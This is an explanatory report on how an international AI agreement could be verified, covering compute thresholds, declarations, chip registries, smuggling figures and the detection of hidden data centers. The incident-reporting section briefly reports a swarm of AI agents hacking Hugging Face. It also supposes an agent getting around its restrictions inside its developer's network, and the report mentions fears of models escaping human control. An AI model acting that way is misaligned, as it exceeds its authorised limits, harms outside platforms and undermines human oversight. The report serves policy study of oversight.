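# What an international AI agreement should verify, and how strictly

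## What does it mean to verify an AI agreement?

Verifying an agreement means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its rules. The practice is familiar from arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Researchers and some governments now want to know whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence, so that a country that promises to limit or monitor its most advanced AI systems can check whether others do the same. As of December 2026, no agreement in force verifies limits on AI development. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification, but their statement is not binding, and neither the United States nor China is among the signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World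 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The accord that President Trump and six American AI companies signed has no legal force either, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

Verification matters because one-sided restraint is risky. Two rivals may both prefer that neither rushes to build a dangerous system, yet each does worst by holding back while the other goes ahead. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, draw the standard lesson that cooperation can last if the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other, can detect a defection and can respond to it quickly. Verification provides the detection, and the prospect of being caught deters some violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification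 of Frontier AI* lists both of these uses along with a third, which is that verification gives a state that keeps the rules a way to show it.

### From chips to a released model

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images and other material they train the model on. Algorithms are the code that turns the data into a working model. Compute is the computing power that runs the code, and it comes mainly from specialized chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that advances in one of these could counteract restrictions on another, as when a better algorithm lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

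Most verification proposals start from compute because inspectors can count chips. Chips take up space, draw power and stay where they are installed, whereas a copy of a data set or a program fits on a disk. Few companies make chips, too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Training, or pretraining, comes first. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The chips run the model on the data repeatedly, and the training code makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips running for months. The developer then fine-tunes the model through further rounds of training that shape its behavior, such as how it follows instructions or which requests it declines. After that, the developer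 tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators, to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards work.

Developers often start using a model themselves, for example to write software or run experiments, before they release it. This is called internal deployment, and it may continue after release. A company that releases a model can keep the weights and let customers send requests to its data centers, or it can publish the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and fine-tune it further, and nobody can recall the copies. Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference, whoever does it. Harack and colleagues note that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have greatly increased the compute used for inference.

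A check at one stage can miss a breach at another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests on a company's public product would not uncover a large deployment that the company kept private. A dishonest operator might also recognize the test questions and fake the results. Counting chips does not show which stage they are used for, because the stages share hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which estimates who uses the world's AI computing power, OpenAI uses its chips for research and training as well as for serving around a billion users.

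### Measuring compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Since companies use many kinds of chips, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million.

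A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement requires a declaration or a license, or bans the activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four of them give numerical thresholds. The lowest threshold for banning training is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest is 10²⁷ FLOP.

A short calculation gives these numbers some meaning. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of that, because moving data between chips takes time. Then 10,000 H100s perform

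10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

or about 3.5 × 10²³ in a day. Such a cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but needs about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A fleet of one million H100s gets there in a month. So under the strictest of these bans a verifier has to notice a mid-sized data center that misbehaves for three days, and under the loosest it can more or less ignore that data center and watch the giants.

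Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Baker and colleagues concede that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may fail to capture the goal behind it. As algorithms improve, developers also need less compute to get the same abilities, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold would have to come down over time to keep covering those abilities.

### Prover, verifier and declaration

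The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover must show that it is complying, and the verifier checks. In an international agreement, the prover is normally a government, which is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be another government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other, or an international organization. In a treaty between equals, each state is both prover and verifier.

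The process starts with a declaration, the prover's own report of what chips it holds and what it has used them for. Then the verifier checks the report. Baker and colleagues organize this work around four things that could be wrong:

- The prover describes a training run or a deployment falsely.
- The prover describes it truthfully, and it breaks a rule.
- The prover runs undeclared work on chips that it did declare.
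- The prover has chips that it never declared.

A false description is the easier problem, since the verifier knows where to look. Hidden work and hidden chips are harder to rule out, because the verifier has to establish that they do not exist. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it once, but no single demonstration can show that it has no secret team or data center. The finite number of chips helps, because the more of them the verifier can tie to permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else.

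The result of a check may well be unclear. If a data center draws more power than its declared work should need, the cause could be a concealed training run or a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such cases with increasingly severe steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks at that site, and a temporary halt to the cluster. A prover gains little by refusing access, because an agreement can define refusal itself as a violation.

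Verification ends with a judgment about whether a party has complied, and deciding how to respond is enforcement. Separate bodies can handle the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspects states and judges whether they have diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. When it finds an apparent breach, it reports to others, chiefly the UN Security Council, who decide on sanctions or any other response. An agreement can therefore have strong verification and weak enforcement, or the reverse.

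Some technology makes verification hard to separate from enforcement. Engineers could design chips that run only licensed work, which would prevent violations that inspectors would otherwise have to look for. Such chips would also give a good deal of power to whoever controls the licenses, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of that power as a penalty.

### What a state can observe alone

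States can monitor each other without consent by using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. These have been enough for some agreements. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspectors, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup, and Harack and colleagues note that every agreement on nuclear weapons before the INF Treaty relied on unilateral observation.

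This method works less well for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), mostly because of their unusual cooling equipment. But an operator can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model, and the building will look the same from above. Spies and hackers sometimes learn more, although their access is intermittent, and a government that catches a violation this way may keep quiet to protect its source.

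Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such evidence. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six layers of verification that could each, if fully built, cover a whole agreement, though they say its effectiveness is unclear. Harack and colleagues give it a supporting role because it makes submitting a false declaration risky but cannot establish what another state's chips compute day after day. The second view seems safer for rules about how chips are used, as opposed to how many there are. Verifying such rules requires the prover to cooperate through inspections, measuring devices and records, and this cooperation creates the conflict between openness and security.

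Records have an obvious weakness, which is that a prover could rewrite them before anyone looks. Cryptography offers a remedy.

A cryptographic commitment is a short string of characters that a one-way formula, called a hash function, computes from a file. The string does not reveal the file's contents. The prover gives the verifier the string when the work takes place and keeps the file. If the verifier later gets to examine the file, it applies the same formula, and changing even one character of the file would produce a different string.

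*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to an entire data center. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the operator must be able to show later that its declared work matches those hashes. The prover can commit to many files and reveal only the ones the verifier picks. It could still commit to an invented record, so Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, wants the computing hardware itself to generate the commitments in a way that the verifier has reason to trust.

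### Two decisions

Negotiators of an AI agreement have to decide what to check and how much certainty to demand, and they cannot settle one without the other. The checks could cover chips and other inputs, training runs, models in use, research, or some mixture. The level of certainty means how likely the verifier must be to catch a given violation, and how soon.

Gaps in coverage limit how sure a verifier can be. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware, and ask how much the remaining 20 percent should worry anyone. The answer depends on the rule and on how much hardware the state has. If the state has five million H100-equivalents, the uncovered million could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, by the calculation above, even if the verifier knew everything about the other four million. If it has 50,000, the uncovered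 10,000 are too few to matter for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would matter for a ban at 10²⁴.

The more certain a verifier needs to be, the more it has to check. Suppose an agreement limits only very large training runs. A developer could split one such run into a thousand small jobs across several data centers. To be confident, a verifier must then also check small jobs, or at least a random sample of them, and chips that are supposedly used only to serve customers.

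Verifying a broad range of activities also has drawbacks. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, because covering smaller work would mean inspecting minor clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise measurement, and methods that rely on sampling and approximation may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. With a fixed number of inspectors and a limited tolerance for intrusion, a state that insists on checking everything could be less sure about the few activities it fears most.

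## How does an agreement's purpose decide what must be checked?

Governments choose a rule because they fear some harm, and the rule determines where a verifier has to look. If they worry that an AI accident in one country will spread before anyone abroad hears of it, they can promise to report serious incidents. If they worry that terrorists will get help from a public chatbot, they can require tests before a model's wide release. A government that fears a rival's secret project will want to hear about every large training run. Governments that expect the next generation of models to escape human control may want large training runs to stop.

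Some fears have little to do with the size of training runs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, focuses mainly on AI systems that do AI research. It proposes thresholds for when such automation is likely to pose severe risks and, once a threshold is passed, incentives for companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. To check that, a verifier would need to see how a company uses its models in-house, and a list of training runs would not help much.

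### A breach has to leave evidence

Some rules cannot be verified. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because a verifier can only check what someone could observe. The United States and China tried a rule of this sort in 2015, when they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking if the intent was to give its companies an advantage. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

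A ban on training models "for offensive purposes" would probably fail in the same way. Negotiators could instead ban certain kinds of training data, or set a maximum score on a test of hacking skill, since both leave something to examine. In its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives examples of claims that are narrow enough to check. One is that certain chips are doing only inference. Another is that the model on those chips is a specific one that passed certain tests. Amodo adds that some verification tools work for several rules and others for a single claim, so engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

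### Four sample rules

Reporting serious incidents is the rule closest to current diplomacy. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a notification system with China for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In November several governments and AI companies signed a French-led declaration that promises "early warning systems" for serious cyber and AI control incidents. The promise is voluntary, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

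A state breaches a reporting rule when an incident meets the agreed definition and no report arrives in time. Some incidents are hard to conceal because an outside victim can complain, as when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But if an agent gets around its restrictions inside its own developer's network, the evidence is the company's logs and whatever its employees are willing to disclose. The verifier therefore needs some way to observe models in use, including those the developer is still testing. It also has to expect concealment. Harack and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret.

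An international reporting rule needs a domestic one to support it, because a government cannot report what its companies haven't told it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could put pressure on governments that ignore violations by treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity, since a host government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before a foreign verifier does.

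A requirement to test models before wide release is easier to verify, because a public release is hard to miss. A developer can breach it by releasing a model that was never tested, releasing one that failed, or testing one model and releasing another. The evidence must therefore show both the test result and that the tested model is the one released. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would check this with confidential computing, a chip feature that lets an agreed program run on secret data. The verifier would confirm that the code and weights in the test match those in deployment. They warn that the science of testing is immature, so a verifier may confirm that a model passed a test that misses the danger.

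Here the finished model and its deployment must be visible, but the developer can keep most of the training private. The exception is when a released model turns out to be easy to misuse, because its behavior alone may not reveal whether the safeguards were weak from the start or someone removed them by fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues note that other parties may want to know which, and they would need evidence about the model's training history to find out. The agreement also needs to define "wide". If the term includes large private deployments by companies or armies, the verifier has to look for systems that nobody announced.

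If an agreement requires states to declare every training run above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, the runs themselves are legal. A state breaches the rule only by failing to declare a run or by describing it falsely. The verifier can work out the size of a declared run from its records. Undeclared runs have no such records, so the verifier has to establish what all the chips not used for declared runs were doing. This includes chips reported as running inference for customers, because an operator could describe a training run that way.

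A halt on training above the threshold calls for much the same evidence, since here too the verifier must rule out a large run that nobody mentioned. Scher and Thiergart describe the argument that a data center would have to make: after the verifier has confirmed the declared work, too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a state has 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a forbidden run takes

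10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

The state's chips supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can tie 95 percent of those hours to permitted work, 3.6 million remain unexplained, which is too few for a prohibited training run. But a developer can pause a run, save the weights and resume later, and after two months 7.2 million unexplained hours have built up. The verifier would have to explain a larger share of the hours each month, or go back and explain some of the old ones.

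The main difference between a declaration rule and a halt is that late discovery does more harm under a halt, because the forbidden model already exists. A state that forgot to declare a run can still declare it afterward, and the other parties learn most of what they wanted to know. Harack and colleagues observe that a verifier can examine the training plan before the run, intermediate versions of the model during it, and nearly all the evidence once it is over. Under a declaration rule, the verifier can wait for the fuller evidence, but a halt works best if the verifier checks plans in advance or can interrupt a run. Governments could also adopt the two rules in sequence. Kimmel describes a proposal, Plan A, that envisions declarations of compute and a pause in training by 2029.

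### Why "every" is a difficult word

It is easier to prove that something happened than to prove that nothing forbidden did, and this affects some of the sample rules more than others. A developer can show that it tested a model by producing the model, the test and the result. To show that it has not trained a forbidden model, it has to let the verifier examine every place where the training could have happened. Harack and colleagues compare this to proof by exhaustion in logic, which proves a claim by checking every possible case.

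Duties to report and declare require more than positive evidence, because a state that says it has declared every large training run is also saying that no other large run exists. The verifier can check each declaration fairly easily, but confirming that none is missing is harder. The IAEA makes a similar distinction when it asks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Likewise, in Amodo's example, the claim that chips do only inference is also a claim that they do no training.

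Negative claims are even harder to verify when the forbidden thing is small. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. Training on the last few documents takes very little computing power, so a verifier who watches for large uses of compute could miss it.

### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues turn the IAEA's distinction into four subgoals. Each rules out one of the four things that could be wrong with a declaration:

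- **Truthful declarations**, including those about work that has nothing to do with AI, such as weather simulation.
- **Compliant uses**, which the verifier might confirm by testing a model's abilities or searching its training data for prohibited material.
- **No undeclared uses** of known data centers on a large scale.
- **No hidden clusters**, whether inside a known data center, at a separate site or scattered across many locations.

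If all four hold, every large use of compute is both declared and compliant. However, a party could combine a small undeclared use at a known data center with a small hidden cluster, which together might amount to a large violation. Baker and colleagues would address this loophole by setting a lower threshold for each subgoal, perhaps half the agreement's overall threshold.

Narrower rules need fewer subgoals. To verify a cap on how many chips a state owns, the verifier only has to rule out hidden clusters, because the cap does not depend on what the chips do. To verify that a company serves customers the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, the verifier only needs truthful declarations. The same reasoning gives these results for the four sample rules:

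| Rule | Truthful declarations | Compliant uses | No undeclared uses | No hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | To confirm a report from logs | No | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Test before wide release | Yes | Yes | If private deployments count | If private deployments count |
| Declare every run above a threshold | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halt training above a threshold | Yes | Yes, by comparing sizes | Yes | Yes |
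| Cap on chips owned | No | No | No | Yes |
| Serve the advertised model | Yes | No | No | No |

A rule that requires incident reporting fits the scheme badly, because a verifier could account for every chip in a country and still not know that something had gone wrong on one of them unless someone read the outputs. Whistleblowers and victims matter more for checking compliance with that rule than chip accounting does.

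If an agreement halts training, the verifier may be able to leave much of the inference unchecked. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could sort work into development and other uses in a way the verifier can check, so that the verifier would examine only the development in detail. But the two are becoming harder to separate, because developers increasingly use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and so some of what looks like inference contributes to training.

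For rules based on a compute threshold, Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification differently, into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the agreement, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. The first task covers the first three subgoals of Baker and colleagues, and the other two divide the search for hidden clusters. This division is useful because lowering the threshold affects the tasks differently. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing hidden chips to become infeasible first, since a smaller facility is harder to tell from an ordinary building.

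### Early and late controls

States can often address the same harm at several stages. To keep AI from helping with biological weapons, they could restrict chips, forbid certain training data, test finished models or monitor what users ask. Harack and colleagues argue that early controls have a larger effect because they shape every later stage. If strict rules on training ensure that no model acquires weapons skills, nobody has to monitor users for misuse of those skills. If the rules also prevent uncontrolled copying of models, a verifier has fewer places to watch for forbidden fine-tuning and inference.

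They also make the political argument, based on research about bargaining between states, that agreements hold up better when they govern the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than when they govern tanks. Because it is also uncertain how much AI will change warfare or the economy, an agreement on how states produce AI systems should remain useful across more of the possible outcomes than one written for particular effects.

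But early controls are imprecise. A security researcher who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it may ask a model the same question. A rule on training cannot permit one and forbid the other, because the difference lies in who is asking and why. Even the request itself may not contain enough information to distinguish them. A company that knows its customers is more likely to tell them apart, so a rule that depends on context has to apply when people use the model.

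Controls on training vary in how precisely they target forbidden runs. One blunt option is to arrange chips in small groups with weak connections between them, which makes large training runs slow and expensive. Inspectors can check this arrangement while learning almost nothing sensitive. However, the arrangement also hampers legitimate work, and Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods could achieve a complete ban. Finer controls could block only the forbidden runs, but the verifier would have to see more of what the chips are doing.

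An agreement can also use a later stage to check an earlier one. If it forbids a type of training data, evaluators can test the finished model for abilities it could have learned only from that data.

The choice between restricting a model's training and restricting its use should depend on whether the harm can be undone. For fraud or ordinary hacking, it makes sense to let developers build the model and then restrict its use, since most uses are harmless and governments can correct mistakes. If the fear is that a model will escape human control, information about how it is used would come too late to help, so a blunt rule on training is easier to justify.

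### When a rule misses the harm

A state could obey any of these rules and still cause the harm that worried the negotiators. Compute is only a proxy for that harm. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might instead require developers to follow an approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to say much about how such an agreement would work.

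The proxy can fail even when everyone complies. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. Similarly, a ban on weapons data may not keep a model from developing dangerous knowledge. Harack and colleagues note that the model might derive it from widely known science.

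Finke describes a tension between accuracy and verifiability in the conditions for loosening a limit. Anyone can verify that a fixed date has passed, but the date may have nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. An expert council's judgment might track the danger better, but governments could easily dispute it. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy whatever condition the agreement set, regardless of its purpose. Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability, assuming that governments take AI risk about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. That ranking is harder to defend for the limit itself, because states have little reason to obey an accurate rule if they cannot check whether their rivals obey it.

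The usual approach is to choose an imperfect rule and revise it. Baker and colleagues would accept a conservative threshold where a rule cannot target the danger precisely, and reassess it periodically. Harack and colleagues want provisions for changing the threshold rapidly, because better algorithms may make smaller runs dangerous, or research may show that only much larger ones are. Finke proposes that the parties create a new organization when the agreement begins. After a fixed period, this organization would specify the conditions for safe development, and the parties could then raise the limit in steps.

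Revising thresholds has limits, because each reduction brings more sites under the agreement and makes hidden ones harder to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a given amount of compute. In their view, verifiers should monitor the most advanced systems so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

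Revising a number is also easier than changing what the verifier measures. If the main danger shifted from large training runs to automated research on existing models, lowering the FLOP threshold would do little to address it. Governments would need another rule, and possibly equipment that takes years to develop and install. Baker and colleagues recommend building a system that establishes which models, data and code a party used. This would reduce the risk of such a delay, because the verifier could apply new tests to the same kinds of records. But the inspected state would have to make far more sensitive material accessible to those tests than it would if the verifier only measured compute.

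## Is it enough to track chips and other inputs?

Chips are easier to count than data or algorithms, and measuring compute exposes less of a developer's work than examining its models and code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that engineers can measure a cluster's capacity from its speed, memory and connections. Compute is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, which makes chips easier to control than programs or data sets that have been widely copied. The Board concedes that excludability makes compute contentious, since some countries already use export controls to keep chips away from others.

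Harack and colleagues add that rules about hardware should stay relevant even if AI methods change, because every AI system needs hardware to run.

The supply chain depends on a few companies at several points besides TSMC's factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the two. Among buyers, five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

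China is partly outside this chain. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, so a registry would need access to Chinese factories too. Their output is small for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because Huawei cannot get enough fast memory.

### A chip's life in a registry

A chip registry is a database of where each chip is and who holds it. Scher and Thiergart's study of verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the study recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers do no AI training and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

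The parties first have to agree on which chips count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each of those chips a unique ID at the factory, either digital or physically marked on the chip. The factory reports how many it has made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that inspectors compare these reports with the factory's production logs in scheduled and surprise audits. Some chips fail testing, so the registry has to follow each one through testing and packaging for the totals to match.

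When a chip changes hands, the seller reports the transfer. Inspectors can compare the report with customs and shipping documents and with what the large cloud companies say they bought. In the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would normally refuse any transfer to a place outside the agreement, and a factory whose output nobody can track would have to stop production.

Comparing records in this way can reveal signs of smuggling even when no registry exists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips.

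The buyer then installs the chip in a declared data center, and inspectors confirm that it is there. They can count the chips, look for signs of tampering and leave cameras behind. MIRI thinks all of this could start almost at once. Inspectors can also estimate a chip's location remotely by having it reply to messages from several servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But today's chips are not secure enough to stop a determined state from faking the replies, so rivals using this method would still need physical inspections or better hardware.

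Chips also wear out, so the registry needs a way to remove them. If an owner could report a chip as scrapped without proof, the verifier would lose track of hardware that might still work. It makes more sense to require that inspectors watch the chip being destroyed, as American and Soviet inspectors did with missiles under the INF Treaty.

Even a complete registry lists owners, who are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a possible remedy. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before providing the chips.

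American export controls have not stopped chip smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. One case in the data is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's catalog of equipment at the company's sites listed about 86,000. No court has established where the rest went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. With a working registry, an inspector would have asked about the difference within weeks.

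This record is not a fair test of a treaty registry, because China never agreed to the American controls and selling the smuggled chips is legal there. A state that had joined an agreement would have to account to the verifier for every chip on its territory, and unexplained chips would count against it. But to set up any future registry, the verifier will still have to find the chips already smuggled.

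### Which chips to register

The newest AI chips are the easiest to cover. A few companies buy most of them, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and engineers can build security features into the next generation. A registry that covered only new chips could record them as they leave the factory, so no one would have to search for old ones.

Older AI chips, which have already spread around the world, lack such features. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chip, such as power and network meters, might make up for this, but leave open whether they would work in every case. Whether old chips matter depends on the threshold. Epoch AI counts an A100, the Nvidia model that preceded the H100, as a little under a third of an H100. A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 300,000 A100s, which would be hard to gather unnoticed, but one of 10²⁴ FLOP would take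 about 3,000. An agreement that bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has to include A100s, while one that restricts only runs of around 10²⁷ FLOP or more can probably leave them for later.

Consumer gaming graphics cards are the most awkward category because they can do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, but millions of private people own them. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, along with ordinary computer processors. MIRI considers most of them too weak to need monitoring yet, and expects that governments will have to revise the definition of an AI chip as algorithms improve. That seems right for the next few years. Registering every gaming computer would be a large intrusion for little gain, at least while a violation takes thousands of data center chips working closely together.

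Starting to register chips early matters more than perfecting the definition. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, roughly 60 percent of all AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. If governments had begun registering new chips a year ago, they would now have less than half as much unregistered computing power to find.

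### Data as an input

An agreement could also try to control training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that verifiers could check where data came from, either today or in the near future. A developer could make a cryptographic commitment to its data set before training begins. The verifier could later search the files for prohibited material, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, or compare a sample of documents with their stated sources.

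This covers only the data that the developer presents. A second data set could exist on a disk anywhere, and because copying data leaves the original intact, a verifier couldn't detect a copy by checking for missing data. Text also has no central supplier like TSMC, since anyone can collect it from the internet or have an existing model write it. To show that a forbidden data set wasn't used to make a model, the verifier has to tie the declared data to a particular training run and then rule out other runs, which again requires accounting for chips. A data rule can usefully supplement a compute rule, but it would be a weak foundation for an agreement.

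### Finding data centers that nobody declared

A registry that starts at the factory does not cover chips that left the factory years ago. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026), is the most detailed public analysis of this problem. For each of their three tasks (controlling monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones), they ask what would happen if a state needed fewer and fewer chips to break the agreement.

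The first two have a fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data center is doing, they can insist that the operator cut its power. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production, which would involve only a handful of factories. Factories for advanced chips are too large and complex to build in secret today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible at some point, but even then they would be easier to find than hidden data centers. Hidden data centers have no such fallback, because they must be found before they can be shut down.

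The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on chips that are already under control. This is understandable, since engineers can make progress there, and even they do not recommend that researchers move en masse to detecting hidden computing power. But the best monitoring equipment covers only the computing power that a state discloses.

Using paper records, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. It could trace another 1.1 million only to Chinese owners as a group, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

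These numbers are less certain than they look. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents, so it probably measures computing power, not individual chips. "Traced" is also too strong, because the ownership figures are estimates from company disclosures, analysts and press reports, and they do not show which country a chip is in, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, so they must be counted under another heading. Losing track of a million H100-equivalents matters because they are enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

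Physical searches for cooling equipment can help find sites that input tracking misses. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents typically uses cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles what hospitals and hotels use, and the cooling for 100 looks like ordinary air conditioning.

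Joshua Clymer's test with satellite images fits this account. He built a classifier, a program that sorts images by whether they show a data center. It recognized every sampled data center above 10 megawatts and none below. But only four were below 10 megawatts, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the program's performance between 3.2 and 10 megawatts is unknown.

Electricity records also help, but they aren't enough on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to visit. Inspectors would also have to check some cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants, because those draw large, steady loads too. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, and millions of other businesses use that much power.

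Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that limit assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult at the top of that range.

They acknowledge that little evidence supports the 10,000 figure. It comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The effect of deliberate concealment is even more uncertain. They also consider only what is technically possible, though companies' objections, legal barriers or national pride could defeat a technically feasible scheme. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

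Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located sites containing 15 percent of the world's AI chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of deployed AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch AI is a research group that relies on satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, so a government with its own satellites should find more. But Epoch AI mostly studies American sites whose owners are fairly open about them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 10 megawatts mostly detectable, while Epoch AI warns that it can miss sites under 100 megawatts. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips yet have no obvious external cooling. A good search can therefore find sites as small as 10 megawatts, but it may still miss some.

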